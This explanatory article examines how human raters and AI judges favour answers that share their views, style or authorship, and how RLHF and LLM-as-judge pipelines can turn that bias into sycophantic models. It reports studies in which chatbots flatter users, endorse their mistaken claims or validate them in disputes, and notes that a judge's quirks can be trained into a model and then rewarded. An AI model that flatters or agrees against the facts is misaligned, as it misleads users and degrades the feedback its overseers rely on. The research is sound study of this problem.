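# How Raters Favour AI Outputs That Resemble Their Own Style and Views

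## Raters, reward models and the three kinds of resemblance

Companies that build AI chatbots rely on ratings to compare models and train new ones. People, and increasingly other AI systems, read the models' answers and record which are better. Raters tend to score an answer higher when it shares their opinions, when it reads like something they would have written, or when they think it is their own work. Similarity bias is the part of this tendency that the answer's quality does not justify.

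Suppose a user asks an assistant whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment, and raters compare two answers, one arguing that it is and the other that the money would do more good on Earth. Both are fluent, accurate and about equally long. Each rater picks the answer that matches their own view, and would probably call it the more competent one. This example simplifies an experiment in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), in which 1,000 people in the UK each discussed one of five debate motions, including one on space exploration, with an assistant instructed to argue for or against it. Supporters of a motion rated the assistant arguing for it as more competent than opponents did, and the reverse held for the assistant arguing against it. Each participant used only one assistant, whereas most rating for AI training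 involves comparing two or more answers side by side.

### From a single rating to a trained model

One person's vote on space policy matters little, but developers collect such votes on tens of thousands of prompts. They use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that raters would score highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard procedure.

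A model that can already follow instructions writes several answers to a prompt, typically between four and nine according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), and human raters rank them from best to worst. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. Some rating screens also ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually keep only which answer won, so the training data don't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

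Developers next train a reward model on the pairs. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the predicted worth of an answer. The Bradley–Terry formula connects those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that 73 raters in 100 would pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.

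The formula does not take into account why a rater chose A. Suppose raters voted on the space question by opinion alone, and 73 in 100 of them supported space programmes. The best-fitting scores would then put the favourable answer about one point ahead, as if it were better by that margin. An evenly divided pool would produce no gap, because opposite leanings cancel, but a leaning that most of the pool shares would still affect the scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same point about the stress that annotators may work under. Independent disturbances around a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent push in one direction remains after averaging. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, without measuring how common such shifts are, but the same arithmetic applies to opinions.

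In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the base policy, which is the model before this optimisation. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves. Both methods train the model towards the answers raters prefer. If raters reward agreement, the result may be sycophancy, in which the model endorses a user's view or flatters the user when the facts or sound judgment call for something else.

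Researchers disagree about how much a recorded choice reveals. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the recipe assumes that raters hold a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions are plausible when one answer is clearly better but doubtful for value-laden questions, where people often form a preference on the spot. Even a sincere choice is only relative because, as Lambert notes, the winner is the best of the answers shown, and all of them may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters' preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data.

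### Language models as judges

Lambert estimates that collecting a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a rating by a language model costs less than a cent. Developers and researchers therefore use model judges, language models prompted to score or compare outputs, for much of this work.

In a widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, the judge receives a question and two answers and must weigh their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must explain its view and then output a verdict of A, B or a tie. It must not favour an answer because of its position, its length or the name of the assistant, but the prompt contains no instruction about answers that match the judge's own opinions or prose.

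Model judges are mainly used to rank systems and to supply a training signal. In ranking, a judge compares two systems' answers to the same set of questions, and the system it prefers more often places higher. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found 37 studies (75.5%) that used judges only for evaluation and three (6.1%) that used them in training; in the remaining nine, judges gave feedback inside systems of several AI agents. The proportions in medicine probably differ from those in the AI industry, since Lambert describes AI feedback as a default method in the later stages of training language models.

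In training, the judge can replace the annotator and label preference pairs, which developers use to build a reward model. It can also score answers directly. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes experiments in which a model writes eight answers to each query and the judge's scores determine which it learns to imitate. Some researchers use the same judge for training and evaluation. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o graded answers on the factual benchmark SimpleQA and also supplied the training reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. GPT-4o had a reference answer to check against, so its own preferences had little influence on the grades. Open-ended questions have no such check, and a judge with a quirk could train it into a model and then give the model a high score for it.

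Model judges also tend to share biases. The three model judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) agreed with human raters about 70% of the time and with one another about 80% of the time. All three tended to favour the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it in more than 60% of comparisons even though the order was random. The higher agreement among models may partly reflect more consistent judging rather than shared preferences. Lambert's rule of thumb, which fits both explanations, is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise but more bias. Collecting more labels from the same judge reduces noise but not bias.

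### What an answer can share with its rater

The rater in the space example shares a view with the chosen answer. An answer can also match the rater in style, which covers vocabulary, length, formatting, warmth and manner of arguing, or in authorship. The rater may really have written the answer, as when a model judges its own output, or may only be credited with it, as when a label attributes another person's or model's text to the rater.

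These resemblances usually occur together, so an experiment has to separate them. Eder and colleagues separated views from manner by assigning each assistant a stance on the motion and, independently, an extroverted or introverted personality. Separating the resemblances is harder when the judge is a model. A model's own answer normally reflects its opinions and phrasing, so self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over others of equal quality, could come from any of the three resemblances. Researchers can change the label without changing the text, rephrase the text but keep its claims, or reverse the conclusion but keep the manner.

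Shared views need a finer division, because many raters judge answers to somebody else's question. An answer can match the truth, the view that the user stated, or the view that the rater holds. Take a user who writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation. An accurate answer corrects the user to Canberra, and a mistaken one confirms Sydney. What each answer agrees with depends on who is right:

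| User's view | Rater's view | The accurate answer matches | The mistaken answer matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Truth, user and rater | None of them |
| Right | Wrong | Truth and user | Rater only |
| Wrong | Right | Truth and rater | User only |
| Wrong | Wrong | Truth only | User and rater |

When the user and the rater are both right, a vote for the accurate answer doesn't show why the rater chose it. Votes are more informative when the two disagree. A rater who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital but prefers an answer confirming the user's belief that it is Sydney is siding with the user, perhaps because a correction seems rude. A rater who wrongly believes it is Sydney and rejects an answer that agrees with a correct user is following their own belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) call this self-agreement. When the user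 and the rater share a mistake, both motives favour the same wrong answer, so the vote doesn't show which one the rater acted on.

That last problem is built into author-coupled labelling, in which the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, so only the top and bottom rows of the table can occur. Common datasets differ on this point. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), Chatbot Arena gathers votes from real users of an open platform, Anthropic's HH-RLHF asks paid workers to choose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Having an independent person rate the answers would separate the two roles, but Lambert notes that in a conversation of several turns, the person typing has to choose an answer before the exchange can continue.

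The table also applies only to claims that are either right or wrong. Many claims don't divide that way, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues sort users' claims under seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable. The worth of space exploration would presumably count as contested or value-based. An answer about it can still contain false statements, but agreeing with its conclusion doesn't show whether the answer is accurate.

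### When a preference counts as bias

A rater who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra should prefer the answer that says so. Raters who are only likely to be right should also prefer answers that match their beliefs, though the case for this is less secure. Suppose a rater is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and compares a "yes" answer with a "no" answer on each. If the answers offer no further evidence, choosing the one that matches the rater's belief selects the truth 80 times, and no other policy open to that rater does better. The other 20 choices still enter the training data as errors. But the rater has reasoned badly only if an answer supplied evidence that should have changed the rater's mind and the rater discounted it because of the conclusion it supported.

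Matching the rater's taste can be legitimate too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy, though neither is mistaken. Resemblance can also be what annotators are asked to judge. For *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), researchers asked annotators to guess which answer a particular famous person would prefer, and told them to assume that people like responses supporting their own viewpoints. The instructions added that a personal preference need not be factual, so annotators could correctly choose an answer that would be wrong in a test of accuracy.

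Definitions of sycophancy face the same difficulty. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires a cue from the user, a shift by the model towards that cue, and a resulting loss of epistemic quality such as accuracy, so agreement without that loss does not qualify. Three annotators who applied these conditions to 48 test interactions gave the same final classification in 86% of pairwise comparisons. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether the user had given a cue was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scoring scheme also covers the opposite mistake, treating a strong challenge to a valid claim as inappropriate pushback.

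A preference for the similar answer counts as bias only if the comparison holds the quality of the answers and the rater's instructions constant. It must also control for order and length, since either can sway a vote regardless of resemblance. One way to hold quality constant is to have different judges score the same answer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compares a model's score for each of its own answers with the average score that models from other families give the same answer. If a judge marks 80 of its own 100 answers correct and the other models mark an average of 70 correct, the gap is ten percentage points. A judge that ranks its own answers first shows no such gap if the other models rate them just as highly.

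The outside standard can also be wrong. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses trained human annotators, three per answer, and all three agreed 81% of the time. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) pools the verdicts of three models, which matched human choices on 74 of 100 test comparisons. If those models share the bias of the judge being studied, the comparison will understate it.

No panel can supply the right answer to a contested question, so the natural test is to give the same answers to raters who hold opposite views. If only quality affected the ratings, supporters and opponents of space programmes would rank an answer for the programmes and an answer against them in the same order. If the rankings flip, the raters' opinions partly explain them, though each group may still believe it is rewarding the sounder conclusion. A sharper test is to plant the same factual error in both answers, because a rater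 who marks down only the answer from the other side is applying two standards.

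## Why people judge by their own views

The psychologist Michael Mahoney once accidentally ran something like the planted-error test. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), he asked 75 reviewers to assess a short manuscript on whether rewarding children for an activity later reduces their interest in it. The reviewers came from the guest list of a behaviourist journal, and behaviourists mostly denied that rewards had this effect. Everyone read the same introduction and method. Two of the groups received manuscripts that differed only in their results, because Mahoney had swapped the labels on two curves so that the data supported behaviourism in one version and contradicted it in the other. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the method 4.2 on average when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they contradicted it. The first group usually recommended acceptance with moderate revisions,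 while the second usually recommended rejection or a major rewrite.

The accident was a typing error in the method section, which described dividing eight children into groups of three. This is impossible, but only 25% of reviewers noticed when the results suited their theory, against 71% when the results went against it. The groups of reviewers were tiny (about 3 out of 12 and 10 out of 14), and Mahoney inferred their views from their link to the journal. Reviewers also tend to prefer positive findings, but that can't easily explain the gap, since both versions reported an equally clear effect. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial showing this preference, in which 210 reviewers found more errors in a paper when it reported no difference between treatments, and gave its identical methods lower scores.

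The typing error is the more worrying result for rating AI answers, because a biased rater can read the unwelcome answer more carefully and lower its score for a real mistake, while missing the same mistake in the other answer. Asking for separate scores on accuracy, reasoning and clarity may not help much, since the score for method and the final recommendation had a correlation of 0.94 among Mahoney's reviewers who saw clear results.

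### How people weigh unwelcome evidence

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the best-known experiment on this subject, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They chose 48 Stanford students, half firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they don't. The researchers varied which finding came with which research design, so neither side's evidence was better overall.

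Students scored each study from −8 to 8 for how well its researchers had conducted it. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and found almost the same pattern. Supporters rated the study that agreed with their view 3.2 points higher than the other, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher.

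The students also reported that reading both studies had strengthened their original views, by 1.5 points among supporters and 1.7 among opponents. This second finding, known as polarization, is much less certain, because the students were estimating their own change of mind and the experiment had no control group. Guess and Coppock got the same self-reports from their participants. But when they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for each side, both supporters and opponents moved towards whatever evidence they had read. Their main paper, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), reports three such survey experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, and none showed contrary evidence strengthening people's original views. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that real polarization happens but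 is infrequent.

People can rate an argument poorly and still learn from it. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock describes an experiment with a newspaper article by a Republican senator calling for a flat tax. On a seven-point scale, the article moved Republicans 1.13 points and Democrats 0.54 points towards the proposal. Coppock thinks several theories of persuasion fail to separate disliking a message from rejecting it. It is easy to make the same error when interpreting preference pairs, since an answer could correct a rater's mistake and still lose the comparison.

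The bias in ratings is well established but moderate in size. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments in which people judged otherwise identical information that either supported or challenged their politics. The average effect was a correlation of about 0.25, and it was about the same for liberals and conservatives. Edwards (1996) found that emotional conviction changes both the size and the form of the bias, so the same raters may be fair-minded about tax brackets but much less so about abortion.

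### Judging on someone else's behalf

An annotator rating answers to somebody else's question has to imagine what that person knows and wants. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed that people start from their own view and adjust it in small steps, stopping at the first result that seems plausible. Their estimate of the other person's view therefore tends to stay too close to their own.

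In one experiment, 96 students heard voice messages, such as one in which a man told a friend that a comedian was so hilarious he had to be seen to be believed. The students knew whether the speaker had loved or hated the show, but the friend didn't. The students had to predict whether the friend would take the message as sarcastic. Those with plenty of time predicted sarcasm in 50% of cases when they knew the speaker had hated the event and 45% when they knew he had enjoyed it, a difference that could be due to chance. Those with three seconds to answer predicted it in 66% of cases when he had hated the event and 28% when he had enjoyed it.

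Offering a prize for accuracy also improved people's guesses about others. People who tasted two colas after learning which was which guessed that 65% of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. Those offered a prize for the best guess said 54%, closer to the 50% found in an earlier test. To test the stopping rule, Epley and colleagues asked some participants for a single estimate and others for the whole range they found plausible. The single estimates fell at the edge of the range nearest to the participants' own view.

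This suggests that annotators who work fast for a fixed fee will rely on their own perspective more than careful annotators do. Paying for accuracy is harder in AI rating than in a cola test, because someone has to know the right answer before rewarding it.

Reminding raters that the user is nothing like them may not stop them from judging by their own views. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, provide some evidence for this. Participants read a story in which someone hides a ball in one container and a sibling then moves it to another. They then estimated how likely the ball's owner was to search each container on returning. In the first experiment, participants who knew the ball's new location gave that container 39% on average, compared with 27% among those who didn't, even though the owner's knowledge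 was the same in both cases. The bias was no smaller when the owner came from another ethnic group or was a dog. Its size is uncertain, since earlier estimates ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. A rater who already understands a topic may well similarly overrate an explanation that would confuse a beginner.

Raters also have to guess what most people would prefer, and they tend to overestimate how many people share their own view. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse without losing course credit, and 48 of them (60%) agreed. Each student then estimated how many others would agree. The average estimate was 62% among those who had agreed and 33% among those who had refused, so only the students who refused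 were far off.

In the same paper, 80 other students answered a question very close to the space example, about a proposal to spend large sums on space exploration. Supporters estimated that 61% of their peers would vote for it, while opponents estimated 52%. That nine-point gap was the smallest for the four stories in the questionnaire, and the average gap was 17 points. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* counts 115 tests of the effect and calls it reliable, and Choi and Cha (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, give its average size as a correlation of 0.31. Choi and Cha also compared 70 European American and 53 Korean students and found the effect in both groups. It was stronger among the Koreans for political expectations and personal problems, but weaker for personality traits.

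Ross and colleagues suggested several causes. People mostly know others like themselves, and their own choice comes to mind most easily. They also fill in the missing details of a vague description in their own way, then assume everyone else is responding to the same situation. Many prompts to AI systems are vague, so two raters may disagree about an answer because each has filled in the missing details differently.

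People also tend to draw stronger conclusions about others whose choices differ from their own. Students who refused to wear the sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who wore it than about someone who declined, while those who agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. Similarly, a rater may see an answer that shares their opinion as a plain description of the world, and the opposite answer as a sign of bias in whoever wrote it.

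### Liking those who agree

Agreement affects how people feel about a source as well as how they assess its arguments. In *Interpersonal Attraction and Attitude Similarity* (1961), the psychologist Donn Byrne collected students' opinions on 26 topics and later showed each student a questionnaire supposedly completed by a stranger. Byrne had filled it in himself to match or contradict the student's answers. The students knew only the stranger's opinions, but those who saw matching answers liked the stranger more and judged the stranger more intelligent, better informed and more moral.

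Byrne and Don Nelson later found that attraction rose linearly with the proportion of opinions two people shared. On a scale from 2 to 14, attraction was about 6.62 + 5.44 × that proportion, so going from half to full agreement added 2.7 points. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008) pooled 313 studies of similarity and attraction and found an average correlation of 0.47. The link was strong when people had never met, but actual similarity no longer predicted attraction in established relationships. An annotator reading two anonymous answers doesn't know who wrote them, so their situation is much closer to that of Byrne's student than to an established relationship.

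Byrne explained the effect by reward, because hearing one's opinions confirmed is pleasant. Other psychologists think people infer that someone who is right, in their view, about important questions probably has other merits too. Either process could lead raters to score an answer they agree with as more competent, but only in Byrne's explanation does the higher score come from pleasure alone.

Raters can't easily tell which is happening in their own case. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people considered themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American. Participants who had rated themselves better than average insisted that these ratings were objective, even after reading how the bias could have affected them. Mahoney's reviewers were similarly confident. They expected their recommendations to agree at 0.72, on a measure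 where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.30. Most annotators will believe they are already impartial, so telling them to be impartial may change little.

### When agreement is evidence of quality

Raters who judge by their own views may still be rational. In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes defended the false consensus effect on the grounds that a person's own choice is a sample of one from the population, and someone who knows nothing else should use it. Suppose every possible share of students willing to wear the sandwich board seems equally likely at first. Laplace's rule of succession then gives an estimate of (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k is the number of people who agreed out of n observed. A student who agreed has observed one person, who agreed, and should estimate two-thirds. A student who refused should estimate one-third. This 33-point gap between two sensible people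 is close to the 29-point gap that Ross and colleagues found.

Relying on one's own view is harder to defend once people know what others think. Krueger and Clement (1994) showed participants the unanimous responses of 20 other people to a question and found that participants' own responses still swayed their estimates. Some influence is legitimate, since by Laplace's rule the estimates of someone who agreed with the 20 and someone who disagreed should differ by about four points. But participants gave their own response more weight than another person's. A rater who has seen a survey of users should mostly set their own taste aside, though it is reasonable to consult it when they have no information about users.

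Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro applied similar reasoning to newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Readers often can't check a report, so they judge a newspaper partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe. This is reasonable if their beliefs are well founded, because accurate newspapers will agree with them more often than careless ones. It also gives newspapers a reason to protect their reputations by slanting the news towards what their readers expect. In the model, newspapers slant the news less when readers are likely to learn the truth later.

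The same inference works for a rater. Suppose a rater is 80% sure that a claim is true, and asks an answerer who is equally likely to be good or poor. Good answerers are right 90% of the time and poor ones 50%. A good answerer will agree with the rater if the claim is true and the answerer is right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or if the claim is false and the answerer is wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). That makes 0.74 in total. A poor answerer agrees half the time, whatever the truth. Bayes' rule then gives:

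P(good, given agreement) = (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 0.60

P(good, given disagreement) = (0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 0.34

Even a rater with no vanity should trust the answerer somewhat more when they agree and much less when they disagree. The rater should also become more or less confident in the claim itself. An answerer of unknown quality is right 70% of the time on average, so a rater who starts out 80% confident should move to 90% after agreement and 63% after disagreement.

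This makes the classic experiments harder to interpret. A student with good reason to think that executions deter murder should suspect a hidden flaw in a study that finds otherwise. In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) built a formal model of both Bayesian and biased learners and argued that some supposed signs of bias are consistent with Bayesian learning. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, likewise notes that not every bias in judging research breaks the rules of good reasoning. When critics raised this objection to the 2018 meta-analysis, Ditto, Chen and colleagues (2019) replied that they had deliberately chosen the studies least open to a Bayesian explanation.

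The behaviour of Mahoney's reviewers is hard to excuse completely. They had the procedure in front of them, so the direction of the data could be evidence only of flaws that the description didn't reveal. Checking a surprising paper harder is a reasonable use of limited time. But the unsurprising paper then gets an easier reading, so reviewers shouldn't assume it has no errors just because they noticed none.

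### Where the inference breaks down

If the claim is instead false but the rater is still 80% sure it is true, good answerers will contradict the rater 90% of the time and poor answerers only 50%. Each contradiction lowers the rater's estimate of the chance that the answerer is good to 34%. Over many answers to claims like this one, that estimate averages 37% for good answerers and 47% for poor ones, so the rater ranks them the wrong way round despite applying Bayes' rule correctly at every step.

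If the rater's confidence is well founded, this happens on one claim in five. On the other four, the good answerers average 57% and the poor ones again 47%, so across all five the good ones average 53% and the poor ones 47%. The poor answerers rank higher only where the rater's favoured answer is wrong more than half the time. Few people are wrong that often in general, but many are on particular subjects, such as parts of medicine or history where misconceptions are common, and those are also the subjects where a better-informed answer would help most.

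The calculation also assumes that the rater and the answerer reached their views independently. If both got the claim from the same popular article, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answerer is good.

Even a rater with well-founded beliefs can go wrong by counting one belief twice. The rater first uses the belief to judge the answerer, which raises the probability of a good answerer to 60% and the answerer's expected accuracy from 70% to 74%. The rater then treats the answer as coming from a 74% reliable source and becomes 92% sure of the claim, when the correct figure is 90%. The extra two points arise because the 74% already includes the effect of the rater's own opinion.

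The error is larger when the answerer disagrees with the rater. The rater marks the answerer down to 64% reliable, so the rater's confidence in the claim falls only to 70% when it should fall to 63%. If the rater hears from two answerers of unknown quality, one on each side, their answers should cancel out and leave the rater's confidence at 80%. For a rater who double-counts, it rises to 88% if the agreeable answer comes first and 86% if it comes second.

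## How people rate AI answers that share their opinions or manner

Eder and colleagues used a debate experiment to test how far these habits extend to AI. Before the discussion, each participant answered four questions that measured how strongly they supported or opposed the assigned motion. The researchers randomly chose a side for the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5. After three to five minutes of chat, the participant rated the assistant on five-point scales.

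The table shows how closely the ratings followed resemblance to the assistant. A positive correlation means that participants who resembled it gave higher ratings.

| Rating | Shared opinion, assistant for the motion | Shared opinion, assistant against the motion | Shared introversion, introverted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Trust | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.19 |
| Satisfaction | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
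| Persuasiveness | 0.27 | 0.25 | Not significant |

Participants who shared the assistant's opinion rated it higher on every scale, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.29. These correlations mean that sharing its opinion accounted for only 2% to 8% of the variation in ratings. Ditto and colleagues found a similar average correlation, 0.25, when people judged political information.

Correlations of this size can still bias a set of preference pairs. In an analysis that included both opinion and personality, each standard deviation of extra agreement raised rated competence by 0.19 standard deviations. Suppose a rater whose opinion is one standard deviation from the middle compares one answer from each side. Agreement then puts the two answers 0.38 standard deviations apart. If everything else that affects the two scores is random and independent, the rater chooses the agreeing answer about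 61 times in 100. The share could be higher in practice, because a rater's general generosity or harshness affects both answers equally and cancels out in a direct comparison.

However, the participants did not all read the same text. Opponents of the motion spent the session arguing with an assistant that favoured it, while supporters had an easier conversation. Part of the gap between their ratings may therefore reflect the opponents' less pleasant exchange. Annotators who read two finished answers don't argue with the assistant, so the effect on them could be smaller.

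Participants answered the four opinion questions again after the chat. Those who disagreed with their assistant rated it less persuasive, yet they moved further towards its position than those who already agreed with it. The correlation between disagreement and movement was 0.19 for the assistant supporting the motion and 0.10 for the one opposing it.

Only 3% of participants began at the end of the opinion scale, so a lack of room to move explains little of this. Eder and colleagues suggest that AI may be unusually persuasive when it disagrees with people. Chance is another possible explanation. Someone whose first answers happened to be more favourable than usual will tend to give less favourable ones the second time, whatever the assistant said. That looks like movement towards an opposing assistant and away from an agreeing one. The experiment had no group that answered twice without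 debating the motion, so how much of the movement came from chance is unknown. Under either explanation, people's ratings were a poor guide to which assistant had changed their minds.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

GPT-5 held a fixed position in that experiment and agreed with some participants by chance. A chatbot can also infer a user's view and endorse it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

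The first two experiments used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose four disputes in which forum users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third experiment, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a model that either supported or criticised them.

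Participants rated the supportive replies higher for quality in all three experiments, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the supportive model 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions.

The forum's verdict is a rough outside standard for the first two experiments, and participants preferred the reply that contradicted it. The third experiment has no such standard. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done, so some users probably had good reason to give it lower ratings.

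The supportive replies also made people less willing to repair the relationship. Participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. A rating taken straight after the reply would not measure this effect.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took replies that avoided judgment as approval. Their experiments therefore can't show whether participants favoured agreement, disliked criticism, or both.

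Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in politics in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, some with a version told to validate their views, and some with a version told to question their views and open them to other perspectives. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 participants and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

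People consistently preferred the validating chatbots to the challenging ones, and chose to talk to the validating ones when they could. They also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Asking raters to report bias may therefore be a poor way to correct their ratings, because the reports may reflect the same preference for agreement. Asking about objectivity may not help much either, since Cheng and colleagues found that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whether they had talked to the supportive model or the critical one.

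In the third experiment, with 1,183 participants, Rathje and colleagues tested emotional support separately from information. Some chatbots validated or challenged people without offering facts, while others supplied facts for one side. Validation explained why people enjoyed the agreeable chatbots, but their more extreme and more certain opinions came from the one-sided facts. A rater may therefore enjoy an answer for its validation while its facts change the rater's views.

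### The gap between accuracy and approval

People also don't always prefer the more reliable answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The accuracy-first version had to judge claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate, while remaining respectful. Another had to be mildly agreeable, a third had to be strongly agreeable, and the default version had no added instructions.

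The researchers then repeatedly challenged each version's answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, the default on 59.6%, the mildly agreeable version on 44.7% and the strongly agreeable one on 8.7%. All four started with similar general knowledge, scoring between 53% and 54.3% on a test without pressure from a user.

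Two hundred people each discussed three policy proposals, including a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The accuracy-first version, which best resisted pressure to give wrong answers, was the least popular. On five-point scales, people rated it 0.78 points below the default for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

Naveed and Fain's study doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. It measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in policy discussions, where participants' opinions were not right or wrong in the same way. The instructions also changed the model's tone along with its readiness to agree. Participants evidently didn't feel respected, even though the model was told to stay respectful. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that participants may have disliked the disagreement, the way the model expressed it, or both.

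Another 198 people used one of the versions for feedback on two emails, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones. Those who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the default. An AI grader that didn't know which version had helped found no clear difference in the quality of the finished emails, though the emails may have been too easy to show a benefit from more independent feedback.

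### How much agreement people want

Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in respect, satisfaction or trust between the default version and either agreeable version. The strongly agreeable version was not the most popular, which suggests that people don't simply like agreement. However, the default was already quite agreeable. On three sets of test questions, it chose the answer matching the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would do so about half the time.

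People may even dislike extra agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning before each decision. They then decided without AI or after talking to a model, which was either ordinary or instructed to be more sycophantic.

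The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and the more sycophantic model was 59 points more likely. Participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

The ordinary model's advice was one-sided but informative. It brought the final choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Adding sycophancy reduced how much people's choices converged. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already give users about as much validation as they want.

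Conlon and Schwardmann's findings are compatible with those of Cheng and Rathje, who compared chatbots that supported people with chatbots that opposed them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary support with stronger support, and none of their models argued against the participant. People may rate a chatbot much lower for opposing them but hardly any higher for extra praise. The stakes also differed, because participants with an investment to make lose something if the advice is empty, unlike people discussing gun control for a few minutes.

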